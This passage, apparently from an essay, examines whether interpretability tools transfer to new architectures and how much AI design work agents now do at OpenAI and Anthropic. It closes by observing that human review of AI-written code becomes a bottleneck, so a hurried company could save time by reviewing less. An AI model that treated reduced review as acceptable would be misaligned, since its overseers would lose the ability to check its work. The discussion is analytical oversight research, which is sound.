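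Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, conclude much more optimistically that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with Pythia's. Their evidence is weak. Even the best-matched pair of features was active together on only 41% of the tokens where either was active. They chose their 35% threshold for alignment after seeing the results, and didn't measure how much overlap to expect by chance.

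So the tools transferred fairly well, but what people had learned about particular features may not have. Adapting tools also takes time. Mamba dates from 2023, but in 2026 Nagaraj and colleagues had to train their own sparse autoencoder because they could find no robust public one for its middle layers. If searches produced a new architecture every month, researchers could fall behind even if every tool were adaptable. Context-First DeltaNet, the machine-found design with two memories, would be a good early test, because work on steering through the state has so far dealt with only one memory.

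### How much design work do AI systems do?

These arguments matter more as AI systems take over more of the design work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company now has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

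People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The share of text may understate the agents' influence on design, since choosing a loss function can take one line and programming the experiment can take hundreds. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

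The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a figure that also comes from the company. The figure measures Claude's share of the code, not of the design, since a person may choose a recipe that Claude then programs. More importantly for understanding, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a project's time is split equally between writing code and reviewing it. If writing becomes ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long, and review accounts for 91% of the time. A company in a hurry would then save the most time by reviewing less. In Humphreys's terms, code that nobody has had time to review is opaque, but not essentially so, and a company can make it less opaque by hiring more reviewers or producing less code.
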